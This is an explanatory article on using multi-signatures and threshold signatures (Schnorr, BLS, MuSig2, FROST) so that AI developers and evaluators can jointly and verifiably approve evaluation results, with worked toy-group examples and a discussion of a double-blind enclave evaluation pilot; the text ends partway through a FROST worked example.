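# Threshold signatures and multi-signatures for joint approval of AI evaluation results

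## What does joint approval of an AI evaluation result involve?

A digital signature is a short piece of data that anyone can check but that only the holder of a secret key could have made. A co-signature proves that two or more parties approved the same statement. The two main types are multi-signatures and threshold signatures. In a multi-signature, each party signs with its own key, and a program merges the parts into one short signature. In a threshold signature, the parties hold shares of a single key, and any large enough group of them can sign together while a smaller group cannot.

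A developer and an outside evaluator may agree that an AI test result counts as released only once both of them, or two out of three named parties, have approved it. If they approve it by email or phone, the public has to take somebody's word for it. With a threshold signature or multi-signature scheme, the parties could instead co-sign a release statement, which is the exact text or data that sets out the result. Anyone with their public keys could then check that they approved the statement and that nobody has altered it since.

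### The double-blind pilot

The need is greatest when both sides have information to protect. An evaluator wants to keep its questions secret, because a model trained on them will score too well. If the evaluator sends them through the developer's ordinary interface, the developer receives them in plain text. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but developers guard those closely. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues more generally that outside testing needs privacy on both sides, and that existing methods protect the evaluator's privacy less well than the developer's.

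One solution is a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer that hides its data from whoever operates the machine and can prove which program it runs. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the list of hashes. Each party can compare these hashes with the ones it expects before sending anything to the enclave.

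On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had put one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, through a double-blind evaluation. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model with unreleased prompts from AILuminate, the MLCommons consortium's safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private set of prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. The parties submitted and approved their code through PySyft, software supplied by the nonprofit OpenMined. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the model's weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

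Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its questions and its evaluation code. Both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One party launches the enclave and pays for it. This earns it a single privilege, the ability to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
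4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock model or a mock benchmark for the other to practise on.
5. Each party uploads its real assets and code, with passages blacked out if it wishes.
6. Each party reads the other's code, together with a proof that the blacked-out passages call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. If satisfied, it sends the enclave a message of approval.
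7. Once both approvals have arrived, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one party or to both, as the parties chose when they submitted the code.

The pilot's software enforced joint approval by requiring two approvals before anything ran. But the parties approved code, and they did so before any score existed. They gave their approval by sending messages to a program inside an enclave, which they then shut down. Trask and colleagues describe no co-signature on the result, and so nothing that a journalist or regulator could check a year later to confirm that Google DeepMind and AVERI both approved a given score. In the AVERI test, some of the judging also happened outside the enclave, where AVERI's staff decrypted and evaluated the model's outputs, so approving the code could not cover that work.

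The paper describes other gaps. Running the model only on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluator could not inspect all of the code or check all of it against a list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders cannot build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system because the build uses private signing keys. The most serious gap seems to be that Google's own services sign and verify the report on what the enclave is running. An enclave's protection rests on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude against its users, and here Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model. A co-signature would not have fixed this, but it would have recorded that AVERI accepted the arrangement and for which result.

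In 2024, before the pilot, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried the method on harmless material: the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the parties would "approve and sign all the code" before it ran, and that a shared log let them review every recorded action. Again the parties signed code, and the result went only to the researcher who had started the job. Creating and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the test and delivering the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people reading and agreeing took up the rest. The 2026 paper also names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Adding a signature at the end would take a fraction of a second of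 computing, so the time would go into deciding whether to sign.

### Approving a plan and approving a result

A 2026 prototype, the "auditor in a box", comes a little closer to a co-signature. It runs an openly available language model in an enclave on private data from two parties who distrust each other. The parties first write a plan that fixes the inputs, each step of the computation and the form of the output. Both sign the plan, including the exact text of all code, and neither can change it without the other's signature. In the worked example, a user submits her chat messages, and an AI company may learn only how many are about work and how many are personal. An append-only log records the signatures and later events. The prototype is still a demonstration in which anyone can log in as either party, so its signatures are not evidence of who consented.

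Even in a finished version, someone who signs a plan accepts the output before knowing what it will be. A developer bound by a signed plan cannot suppress a bad score by withholding its approval afterwards, though in the double-blind pilot a party that hosted the enclave could still have shut it down. Approval after the run lets a party catch a broken scoring script before the wrong number is released, but also lets it veto numbers it dislikes. Selective release is a realistic concern. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading developer tried 27 private variants of a model on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and then published the best one.

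The parties can sign the plan first and the result later. If they publish the signed plan but no signed result appears, outsiders at least know to ask about it.

### What the enclave signs and what a party signs

Enclaves can sign evaluation results themselves, and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that relies entirely on these signatures. The auditor loads its test code and dataset into an enclave in encrypted form, and the developer does the same with its model. The enclave runs the test and produces one aggregate result. The hardware then signs a certificate that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the dataset, and the certificate goes into a public log. The prototype ran three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on a compressed version of the open model Llama 3.1. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000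 tokens (word fragments), roughly double the $2.61 it cost on a machine with the same computing power and no enclave.

The signing key in that system belongs to the hardware vendor, which is Amazon in the prototype. The signature is evidence that a particular program, given particular inputs, produced a particular output. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes the same kind of certificate for commercial AI services. The certificate identifies the code that is running, and a client compares it with published fingerprints. Nobody at the developer or the auditor has to look at the result before it becomes public, and neither organization signs it.

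If the evaluator's answer sheet contains a mistake, the program could mark correct refusals as failures and report a score of 62 per cent. The enclave's signature on that score would still be valid, because the program did run and did print 62. Only a party that examines the result can object to it. However, a developer and an evaluator could co-sign a score of 62 per cent for a test that never took place, and their signatures would also be valid. A careful release would therefore carry both the enclave's signature and those of the developer and evaluator, for instance by including the enclave's certificate, or a hash of it, in the release statement.

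### How close anyone has come

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a developer and an evaluator putting a multi-party signature on an AI evaluation result. Much of the field does not yet sign results. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing AI agents, currently produces unsigned reports that anyone handling them could edit, though signed attestations are planned. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a blockchain on which one language model judges another. The judge commits to a sealed score and later reveals it, and a program on the blockchain checks that the two match. This prevents the judge from changing the score after committing to it, but the score still comes from a single judge.

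Some work in neighbouring areas does use signatures by several parties. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) concerns decisions about AI agents that have halted, and includes a test with three signers, Alice, Bob and Carol. The checking program rejected Alice's signature alone when the rule required two signers, and Alice's and Bob's together when it required three. It also rejected one genuine signature accompanied by one forgery in all of 1,000 trials, and detected an attempt to count Alice's key twice. The test is a useful check that the program counts signers correctly, but it is weak evidence of security because the forger signed with a random key that was not on the register, which any working scheme will catch.

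The nearest proposal in AI governance concerns hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses AI chips that would enforce agreed rules. It suggests requiring signatures from k of n parties to change the rules, with a stricter requirement for replacing the whole system than for adjusting one number within a set range. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), sketches a version in which every approver, probably a major state or a group of states, must sign each new set of rules. The rules expire after a period such as three months, but a majority can extend them. An evaluation agreement could similarly require everyone's signature to publish a result but fewer to keep it in force.

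*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also warns that, while a signature proves that the parties signed something, proving that they did not sign something would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key. The same limit applies to evaluation results, so a co-signature on a favourable result cannot rule out that the same parties signed an unfavourable one and withheld it.

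### Keys and Schnorr signatures

In the example used from here on, party 1 is the developer, party 2 is the evaluator, and party 3 is a neutral institute that both of them trust. Under a 2-of-3 rule, any two of the three parties can approve the release of a result, so the evaluator and the institute can release one over the developer's objection. Parties who do not want that need a different rule, such as 3-of-3.

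The mathematics begins with a group, which is a set of elements and an operation that combines any two of them into another element of the set, in such a way that every step can be undone. Signature schemes use groups of prime order, meaning that the number of elements, q, is a prime number. Such a group has a generator g, an element whose powers run through the whole set. Here is a tiny one. Start from 1, keep multiplying by 2, and each time keep only the remainder after division by 23:

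1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, and then 1 again.

That makes 11 elements, so q = 11 and g = 2. The sequence repeats after 11 steps, so exponents matter only modulo 11. For example, 2^18 is the same element as 2^7.

A secret key is a random exponent s, and the matching public key is Y = g^s. In the toy group, s = 7 gives the public key 13, the remainder of 2^7 = 128. Computing Y from s is quick even for enormous numbers. Recovering s from Y is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a practical way to solve it on an ordinary computer when the group is large and well chosen. In the toy group, a reader can find s in the list above. Real schemes use groups with about 2^252 elements, usually built from points on an elliptic curve, where the convention is to write the operation as addition instead of multiplication.

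The Schnorr signature, named after the German mathematician Claus Schnorr, turns this one-way street into a way of signing. To sign a message m, the holder of s does the following:

1. Pick a nonce r, a secret random number for this one signature, and compute R = g^r.
2. Compute the challenge c = H(R, Y, m), where H is a hash function whose output is a number modulo q.
3. Compute z = r + c·s modulo q. The signature is the pair (R, z).

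Anyone who knows Y and m can recompute c and then check that

g^z = R · Y^c.

The check works for an honest signer because g^z = g^(r + c·s) = g^r · (g^s)^c = R · Y^c. In the toy group, take s = 7 and r = 4, so that R = 2^4 = 16, and suppose the hash is c = 3. Then z = 4 + 3·7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11. The left side of the check is 2^3 = 8. On the right side, Y^c = 13^3, which is 12 modulo 23, and 16·12 = 192, which is also 8 modulo 23, so the signature is valid.

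Someone who doesn't know s could easily forge a signature if they knew the challenge c in advance. They could choose any z and then solve the equation for R. The hash prevents this because c depends on R, so a forger has to commit to R before they can know c. Reliably answering a challenge they couldn't predict requires knowing s.

The signer must protect the nonce as carefully as the key, because signing two messages with the same nonce can reveal the key. Suppose the signer uses r = 4 again for a second message whose challenge is 5. Then z = 4 + 5·7 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11. An onlooker sees the same R twice, subtracts the two values of z to get 6 − 3 = 3, and subtracts the challenges to get 5 − 3 = 2. So 2·s = 3 modulo 11, and the only solution is the secret key, s = 7.

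FROST is the best-known threshold version of this scheme. As specified in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, its only cryptographic building blocks are a group of prime order and a hash function. The specification comes from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), a research body that works alongside the internet's standards organisation. FROST also needs a way to divide s among several parties.

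### Dividing a secret among three parties

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It rests on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves the line's slope open. To share the secret 7 under the 2-of-3 rule, choose a random slope, say 3, and form the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11.

The secret is the value at x = 0. Each party receives the value at its own number:

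- the developer gets f(1) = 10,
- the evaluator gets f(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11,
- the institute gets f(3) = 16, which is 5 modulo 11.

These values are the signing shares. The developer's share, 10, reveals nothing about the secret. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 10; if it were 1, the slope would have to be 9, and so on. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely. This holds however much computing power the developer has, whereas enough computing power would solve the discrete logarithm problem. For a general t-of-n rule, the line becomes a polynomial of degree t − 1, and t − 1 shares together still reveal nothing about the secret.

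Two parties can recover the secret by multiplying each share by its Lagrange coefficient and adding the products. Party i's coefficient is the product of j/(j − i) over every other party j in the quorum (the parties taking part). Division modulo 11 means multiplying by an inverse. For example, the inverse of 2 is 6, because 2·6 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11.

Let the developer and the institute form the quorum. The developer's coefficient is 3/(3 − 1) = 3/2 = 3·6 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The institute's is 1/(1 − 3) = −1/2 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11. The sum is 7·10 + 5·5 = 95, and 95 leaves a remainder of 7. The other pairs arrive at the same number:

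| Quorum | Coefficients | Sum | Modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and evaluator | 2 and 10 | 2·10 + 10·2 = 40 | 7 |
| Developer and institute | 7 and 5 | 7·10 + 5·5 = 95 | 7 |
| Evaluator and institute | 3 and 9 | 3·2 + 9·5 = 51 | 7 |

The developer's coefficient is 2 when it works with the evaluator and 7 when it works with the institute, so a party has to know who else is taking part before it can compute its part of the sum. Whoever carries out the sum this way learns the whole secret key and could then sign alone. A threshold signature scheme avoids this by applying the same coefficients to pieces of a signature, so nobody combines the shares themselves.

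## How can parties sign one result with keys of their own?

### A list of separate signatures

The simplest co-signature is a list of ordinary signatures. The developer, the evaluator and the institute each sign the same release statement with their own key. They publish the signatures together, noting which key made each one. To apply the 2-of-3 rule, a reader checks each signature against the matching public key and counts the valid ones.

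Such a list is short. *BLS Signatures* (Boneh, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) gives sizes of 64 bytes per signature and 32 per public key for ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve signature. Three signatures take up 192 bytes and ten take up 640, about the length of a paragraph of text. A typical laptop checks one in 79 microseconds, so it can check all ten in less than a millisecond.

Software distributors already do this with The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for protecting software updates from tampering. Its root file lists the trusted keys for each role in the update system and how many of them must sign. Each signed file includes its signatures and identifies the key used for each one. The program that downloads the update checks the signatures and counts no more than one per key. To replace a key, the keyholders issue a new root file signed by enough keys from both the old set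 and the new set. Parties to an evaluation agreement could change their membership in the same way, and readers could trace each new list of keys back to the previous one.

A program that checks for a threshold of signatures must count each key only once, and at least two programs failed to do this. OSV's *GHSA-pwqf-9h7j-7mv8* (2020), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that TUF's own reference program counted several signatures from one key as separate approvals. The entry has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2020-15093 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes the same mistake in tough, a separate TUF library, where an attacker could copy one valid signature until the count reached the threshold. In both cases, the bug was in the few lines of code that counted the signatures, not in the signatures themselves. Under a 2-of-3 rule,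 an evaluator could have exploited such a bug by submitting its own signature twice.

Sigstore, a free service for signing software, protects its most important keys with TUF. According to CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021), the project picked five keyholders from different companies, industries and regions. They were to create their keys on hardware tokens during a live stream, and all five were to sign the first root file. Sigstore's *Threat Model* gives the threshold for later changes as three signatures out of five. The instructions for Sigstore's root-signing repository give the same numbers, with one hardware key per keyholder. The keyholders come from companies and universities and rotate over time, according to Sigstore's *Security model*. The root file is public and includes the threshold, so anyone can check how many signatures are required on a given day.

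Sigstore's arrangement has a few people in separate organisations, a majority rule and a public record, which is close to what an evaluation agreement needs. It works with separate signatures, and even ten parties would have little reason to want anything more. Each organisation can keep the type of key its security staff already know how to look after, since a list can mix types. Nobody has to run a joint setup, and readers can see who signed. Combining the signatures would save a few hundred bytes, which doesn't matter on a web page that already carries a report and charts.

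Merged signatures are worth using when there are many signers. The Ethereum blockchain, for example, has committees of at least 128 validators (the computers that vote on each new block), and every network participant has to check their votes. A merged signature might also suit an evaluation panel if the signature has to fit in a small space, such as a blockchain record, or if the checking program accepts only one signature at a time.

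### Merging signatures with BLS

BLS takes its name from Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham, who published it in 2001. It allows anyone to combine several signatures on one statement into a single signature of the same size. The unusual ingredient is a pairing, a function e that takes two group elements and returns another. The inside of a pairing is difficult mathematics, but a user of BLS needs only one property:

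e(u^i, v^j) = e(u, v)^(i·j).

So an exponent can move from one input to the other: e(u^i, v) = e(u, v^i). A function that returned 1 for every input would also have this property, but cryptographers exclude it.

In the toy group of 11 elements, a reader can pair two numbers by looking up their exponents in the list of powers of 2 and multiplying those exponents. For example, 4 is 2^2 and 8 is 2^3, so their pairing is 2^6, which is 18 modulo 23. In a real group nobody can look up the exponents, but a computer can still calculate the pairing in about a millisecond.

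Let the developer's secret key be a and its public key A = g^a. To sign a release statement, the developer does two things:

1. It hashes the statement to a group element M. Cryptographers call this hashing to the curve, because the group consists of points on an elliptic curve.
2. It raises M to its secret key. The signature is S = M^a.

A reader who has the statement can compute M too, and then checks that

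e(g, S) = e(A, M).

The two sides agree for an honest signer because the exponent a can move from one argument of the pairing to the other, so e(g, M^a) = e(g^a, M). In the toy group, if a = 7 and the statement hashes to M = 8, then A = 13 and the signature is 8^7 mod 23 = 12. The pairings e(2, 12) and e(13, 8) both equal 12.

The hash must map the statement to a curve element whose exponent nobody knows. If it instead mapped the statement to an ordinary number k and set M = g^k, anyone who saw one genuine signature, g^(k·a), could sign other statements at will. For example, if another statement hashed to 2k, its signature would be the square of the one they had seen.

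Now the evaluator signs as well. Its secret key is b = 2, its public key is B = 4, and its signature on the same statement is 8^2, which is 18. The coordinator, the party or program that collects the parts, multiplies the two signatures:

M^a · M^b = M^(a+b), or 12·18 = 216, which is 9 modulo 23.

The reader multiplies the two public keys:

A · B = g^(a+b), or 13·4 = 52, which is 6 modulo 23.

The final check has the same form as before, with the merged key in place of the single one: e(g, S) = e(A·B, M). Pairing 2 with 9 gives 9, and pairing 6 with 8 also gives 9, so the merged signature is valid. Each additional party adds one factor to the merged signature and one to the merged key, and the check still takes two pairings. In the additive notation for curves, the coordinator adds signatures and the reader adds public keys.

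Merging signatures requires no secret, so the coordinator needs no special trust. Boneh, Drijvers and Neven (2018) point out in *BLS Multi-Signatures With Public-Key Aggregation* that merging can happen long after the signers have gone offline. The developer might sign on Monday and the evaluator on Thursday, without being online at the same time. BLS signers also have no nonce to guard, because the same key and statement always produce the same signature.

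Merging does not make one party's consent conditional on another's, because the developer's part is a complete signature that anyone who receives it can publish alone. Anyone who has the merged signature and the evaluator's part can also recover the developer's part by dividing the first by the second. A party should therefore send its part only when it is willing to have it made public. The coordinator should check each part before merging, because one bad part makes the merged signature invalid, and checking the merged signature does not reveal which part was bad.

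### Sizes and the state of the standard

The current text for programmers is version 07 of an Internet-Draft, which Boneh and colleagues issued in July 2026 through the IRTF's cryptography group. Their examples use the BLS12-381 curve, where elements take 48 bytes in one group and 96 in the other. Implementers can put public keys in either group and signatures in the other. The table totals the bytes a reader needs.

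| Method | 3 signers, signatures only | 3 signers, with public keys | 10 signers, signatures only | 10 signers, with public keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ECDSA signatures | 192 | 288 | 640 | 960 |
| BLS with short signatures | 48 | 336 | 48 | 1,008 |
| BLS with short keys | 96 | 240 | 96 | 576 |

Counting public keys, BLS with short signatures takes 48 bytes more than the plain list, however many parties sign. Boneh and colleagues therefore recommend short keys to anyone who merges signatures. If all parties must sign every time, they can publish one merged key in advance, and the key and signature together then take 144 bytes for any number of signers.

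BLS is also slower for small groups. On the same laptop, checking a BLS signature takes about 2,700 microseconds, 34 times as long as for ECDSA. Checking a merged signature takes hardly any longer as more parties sign, so BLS catches up with a list of ECDSA signatures at around 35 signers, though in either case the difference is too small for someone reading an evaluation report to notice.

A standard for BLS has been in development since 2019 and is still unfinished. Version 07 of the draft expires on 7 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Its intended status is "Informational", which is weaker than an internet standard, and it still lacks worked examples against which programmers could test their code. Under the IETF's standard notice, such drafts should be cited only as work in progress. The scheme has still had plenty of use, because Ethereum's validators sign with it. Parties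 who adopt BLS for evaluation results should write the draft's version number and their chosen options into their agreement, because a program with different options will reject a valid signature.

The draft requires the checking program to reject a public key of 1. A party whose secret key is 0 has this public key, and 1 is then its valid signature on every statement, so it could later deny having approved any particular result. The program must also reject anything that is not a proper element of the group. Boneh and colleagues mention that some existing programs skip part of this checking, which may allow forgeries.

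### How one party can forge the other's approval

Multiplying public keys creates a weakness that a list of separate signatures does not have. Suppose that the developer has registered its public key A and the evaluator has yet to register. The evaluator picks a secret number x and registers

B = g^x · A^(−1),

where A^(−1) is the inverse of A. A reader who later merges the two keys gets

A · B = A · g^x · A^(−1) = g^x.

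The developer's key has cancelled out and the evaluator knows x, so the evaluator can compute M^x for any statement and present the result as a signature by both parties. This rogue-key attack passes the check e(g, M^x) = e(A·B, M) even though the developer has signed nothing.

Suppose the developer's key is again 13 in the toy group, where multiplication is modulo 23. The inverse of 13 is 16, because 13·16 = 208, which reduces to 1. The evaluator picks x = 5, so g^x = 9, and registers 9·16 = 144, which reduces to 6, as its key. A reader multiplies the two keys, 13 and 6, and gets 78, which reduces to 9. For a statement with M = 8, the evaluator computes 8^5, which reduces to 16. The forged approval passes because pairing g = 2 with 16 and pairing 9 with 8 both give 16.

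If the developer registered last, it could do the same to the evaluator and then produce a joint approval of a flattering score by itself. In a group of ten, the last party to register could cancel the other nine keys at once.

The evaluator does not know B's secret key, x − a, because a is the developer's secret. *Tightly Secure Non-Interactive BLS Multi-Signatures* (Bacho and Wagner, 2024) shows that the evaluator can still produce a valid signature for B once the developer has signed the same result. It takes the developer's genuine part, M^a, and submits M^x divided by M^a, which is M^(x−a). Even a coordinator who checks every part would see nothing wrong, so the rogue key could stay in the register through a dozen honest releases before the evaluator used it for a forgery.

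### Proof of possession

The most direct defence is to require each party to prove that it knows the secret key behind its public key. With BLS, the proof is a signature on the public key itself. The evaluator hashes its public key B to a group element N and uses its secret key b to compute and submit N^b. Like any BLS signature, the proof is 48 or 96 bytes, and anyone can check it with two pairings.

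A rogue evaluator cannot produce it. For the key B = g^x · A^(−1), the proof would have to be

N^(x−a) = N^x / N^a.

The evaluator can compute N^x, but only the developer can compute N^a, because it is the developer's signature on N. The same formula explains why the draft requires the hash for proofs to differ from the hash for statements. If they were the same, the evaluator could get N^a, the missing factor, by asking the developer to sign B, which would look like a harmless string of bytes.

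A party makes its proof once and can then use the key for years. Whoever checks the co-signature has to know that every key on the list came with a valid proof. Boneh and colleagues warn that without this, the fast check gives no protection against forged merged signatures. A journalist who finds two public keys on a website and multiplies them together without checking for proofs would be unprotected. The parties should therefore publish the proofs next to the keys, and checking programs should reject any key without one.

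Boneh, Drijvers and Neven consider such proofs difficult to enforce in practice and poorly suited to cryptocurrencies. Baldimtsi, Chalkias and colleagues add in *Subset-optimized BLS Multi-signature with Key Aggregation* that blockchain validators change keys often and would need a new proof each time. Neither objection matters much for three organisations that each register one key, perhaps in person, and keep it.

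The draft also lets parties skip the proofs if each puts its own public key in front of the statement before signing. The developer and the evaluator then sign different texts, which hash to different elements, so a rogue key can't cancel out another party's key. The reader has to compute a separate pairing for each party, so three signers require four pairings instead of two. This is a good tradeoff for a small panel, and it removes a step that someone could forget.

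### The Boneh-Drijvers-Neven coefficients

Boneh, Drijvers and Neven found a defence that keeps the two-pairing check and requires no proofs at registration. They adapted it from earlier work on Schnorr signatures, and it changes only the merging. Each party signs as usual. The coordinator then hashes the full list of public keys to get one coefficient per party, a number between 1 and 2^128. With coefficients u for the developer and w for the evaluator, the merged signature and the merged key become

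S = (M^a)^u · (M^b)^w and K = A^u · B^w.

The reader computes the same coefficients from the same list of keys and checks that e(g, S) = e(K, M).

Consider what happens to the rogue key B = g^x · A^(−1). The exponent behind K is now

u·a + w·(x − a) = w·x + (u − w)·a.

The developer's secret a cancels only if u and w are equal, and two such hash values match about once in 2^128 tries. With u = 2 and w = 3 in the toy group, K is 13^2 · 6^3, which equals 3, or 2^8, modulo 23. The evaluator knows x = 5 but would need the exponent 8 to sign alone, and in a group of realistic size it cannot find that exponent.

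An evaluator could also try to account for the coefficients by choosing B so that B^w cancels A^u. To do that, it would need to know u and w before choosing B. But B is part of the list that goes into the hash, so any change to B gives new values of u and w, and the evaluator has to start again. The challenge in a Schnorr signature stops forgers in the same way.

Boneh, Drijvers and Neven support this with a proof that runs a hypothetical forger twice. After the first run produces a forgery, the proof rewinds the forger to the point where it asked for the coefficients, changes the honest party's coefficient, and runs the forger again. If it forges a second time with the same list of keys, dividing one forgery by the other removes every key except the honest party's. This leaves the solution to a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, so an efficient forger should not exist.

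The draft's three standard options do not include this defence, so parties who want to use ordinary BLS software will probably find proofs of possession easier.

### From "everyone signed" to "enough of them signed"

A basic merged signature shows that everyone on a list signed. For a 2-of-3 rule, the coordinator adds a bitmap, a row with one bit per party. If the order is developer, evaluator, institute, the bitmap 101 means that the developer and the institute signed. The reader counts the ones, stops if there are fewer than two, multiplies the public keys of the marked parties and runs the usual check. A bitmap for ten parties fits in two bytes. Because each party has only one bit, the bitmap also prevents the double-counting bug that affected TUF.

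Only the reader's program can enforce the threshold. A signature with the bitmap 100 is a valid signature by the developer alone, so the program has to check that enough parties signed. The parties therefore have to publish the threshold along with the list of keys, and it would be sensible to repeat it in the release statement. Anyone can also see from the bitmap who signed, which some parties may not want.

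Combining bitmaps with the coefficients leaves a gap in the security proof. In the full published version of the Boneh-Drijvers-Neven scheme, each party works its coefficient into its own signature, and the coefficient depends on the list of everyone who will sign. The proof assumes that each signer knows that list beforehand. In blockchain projects, however, validators generally sign first, the coordinator merges whatever arrives in time, and the bitmap records who signed. The original proof does not cover this practice, because a forger could name one set of signers in the first run and a different set in the second, and the keys would no longer cancel. The blockchain project Elrond went further and computed each coefficient from the signer's own key alone, without offering a security analysis of the change. Projects that combined bitmaps with proofs of possession also lacked a security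 proof for subsets at first, but cryptographers have since supplied one.

Nobody appears to have forged a signature through this gap in the security proof, but a small panel can avoid it anyway. The simplest way is to use proofs of possession, for which the security proof now covers subsets. Alternatively, the parties can treat each possible quorum as a separate group. Under a 2-of-3 rule there are three pairs, each with its own merged key, and both members of a pair sign. Boneh, Drijvers and Neven suggest this for moderate numbers of combinations, with a hash tree to keep the published list short. A 6-of-10 rule has 210 combinations, which is still manageable.

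Baldimtsi and colleagues fix the coefficients once, against the full list of possible signers, and then let any subset sign. They had large blockchains in mind, and with 500 signers their method saves 150 to 180 milliseconds when merging. But the security argument is strongest for small groups. A rogue party would have to find a subset of signers whose coefficients add up to the right value. Ten parties form only 1,024 subsets, against roughly 2^255 possible values, so almost certainly no such subset exists. With 500 parties, there are enough subsets that suitable ones do exist, so security depends on how hard it is to find one.

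### MuSig2, the Schnorr counterpart

Parties who prefer Schnorr signatures can use MuSig2, which Jonas Nick, Tim Ruffing and Yannick Seurin published in 2020. Schnorr signatures made separately can't be merged, because every party has to answer the same challenge, which depends on everyone's nonces. The signers therefore have to exchange messages, which MuSig2 does in two rounds. Each party first sends g raised to each of two fresh nonces, which it can do before the release statement exists. Once the parties have the statement, a hash determines how to combine each party's two values, everyone computes the same challenge, and each party replies with a single number. The coordinator adds up these numbers. MuSig2 protects against rogue keys with coefficients hashed from the list of public keys, so nobody has to supply a proof of possession. The result is an ordinary 64-byte Schnorr signature,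 which existing software can check against one merged key without any pairing. Each party must still guard its nonces, and if any party behind the merged key fails to answer, there is no signature. Three parties with a 2-of-3 rule could avoid this problem by making a merged key for each pair, while a larger group would do better to hold shares of a single key, which both Schnorr and BLS signatures allow.

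## How can parties sign one result with a shared key?

When the parties hold shares of one key, readers check every result against the same group public key, whichever quorum signed it. FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg designed in 2020, does this with Schnorr signatures. In June 2024 the IRTF issued the FROST specification as RFC 9591, one of the numbered documents in which the internet's technical bodies publish their work. It records the consensus of a research group, so it is not an internet standard. Unlike the BLS draft, though, it is final and includes worked examples that programmers can test their code against.

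Before signing, each party i needs its signing share s_i of the group's secret key s. Everyone also needs the group public key Y = g^s and a public share for each party, Y_i = g^(s_i). RFC 9591 assumes the parties already have all of these.

### The two rounds of FROST

A coordinator runs each signing session. It picks the quorum, passes messages between the parties, combines their answers and publishes the signature. It never receives a secret, and FROST is designed to resist forgery even if the coordinator colludes with t − 1 of the parties. A server at the institute or a program run by the evaluator could act as coordinator. The parties can also work without one if each sends its messages to all the others.

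In round one, each party in the quorum picks two nonces, d_i and v_i, and computes

D_i = g^(d_i) and V_i = g^(v_i).

Each party sends D_i and V_i to the coordinator and keeps the nonces secret. These two group elements are its commitments, which fix the nonces without revealing them. Round one does not involve the release statement, so the parties can complete it before the result exists.

In round two, the coordinator sends every party the release statement m and a list B of everyone's commitments. Each party confirms that its own entry in the list is correct and decides whether it is willing to sign the statement. If so, it computes five things:

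1. A binding factor for each party in the quorum, b_i = H′(Y, m, B, i), where H′ is a second hash function.
2. The group's commitment R, which is the product of D_i · V_i^(b_i) over the quorum.
3. The challenge c = H(R, Y, m), exactly as in an ordinary Schnorr signature.
4. Its own Lagrange coefficient L_i for this quorum.
5. Its signature share, z_i = d_i + b_i·v_i + c·L_i·s_i modulo q.

The party sends z_i to the coordinator and deletes both nonces. The coordinator adds up the signature shares to get z, and the finished signature is the pair (R, z). A reader checks it with the ordinary Schnorr equation,

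g^z = R · Y^c.

This works because the quorum's z_i values add up to z = r + c·s, which is what a single signer holding the secret key s would have computed. The nonce terms add up to r, the exponent behind R. The remaining terms add up to c times the sum of L_i·s_i, and that sum is s. No party or coordinator learns r or s, because each signing share enters the sum already multiplied by the challenge and masked by nonces.

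### A worked example

In this example, the developer (party 1) and the institute (party 3) sign in the toy group, where g = 2, exponents work modulo 11 and group elements modulo 23. The secret key is 7 and the group public key is 13. The two parties' signing shares are 10 and 5, and their Lagrange coefficients are 7 and 5. A real session would use hash functions to compute the binding factors and the challenge, but this example uses hand-picked values of 3 and 5 for the binding factors and 8 for the challenge.

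| | Developer (party 1) | Institute (party 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonces | 4 and 2 | 6 and 9 |
| Commitments | 2^4 = 16 and 2^2 = 4 | 2^6 = 18 and 2^9 = 6 |
| Combined nonce | 4 + 3·2 = 10 | 6 + 5·9 = 51, or 7 |
| Key term | 8·7·10 = 560, or 10 | 8·5·5 = 200, or 2 |
| Signature share | 10 + 10 = 20, or 9 | 7 + 2 = 9 |

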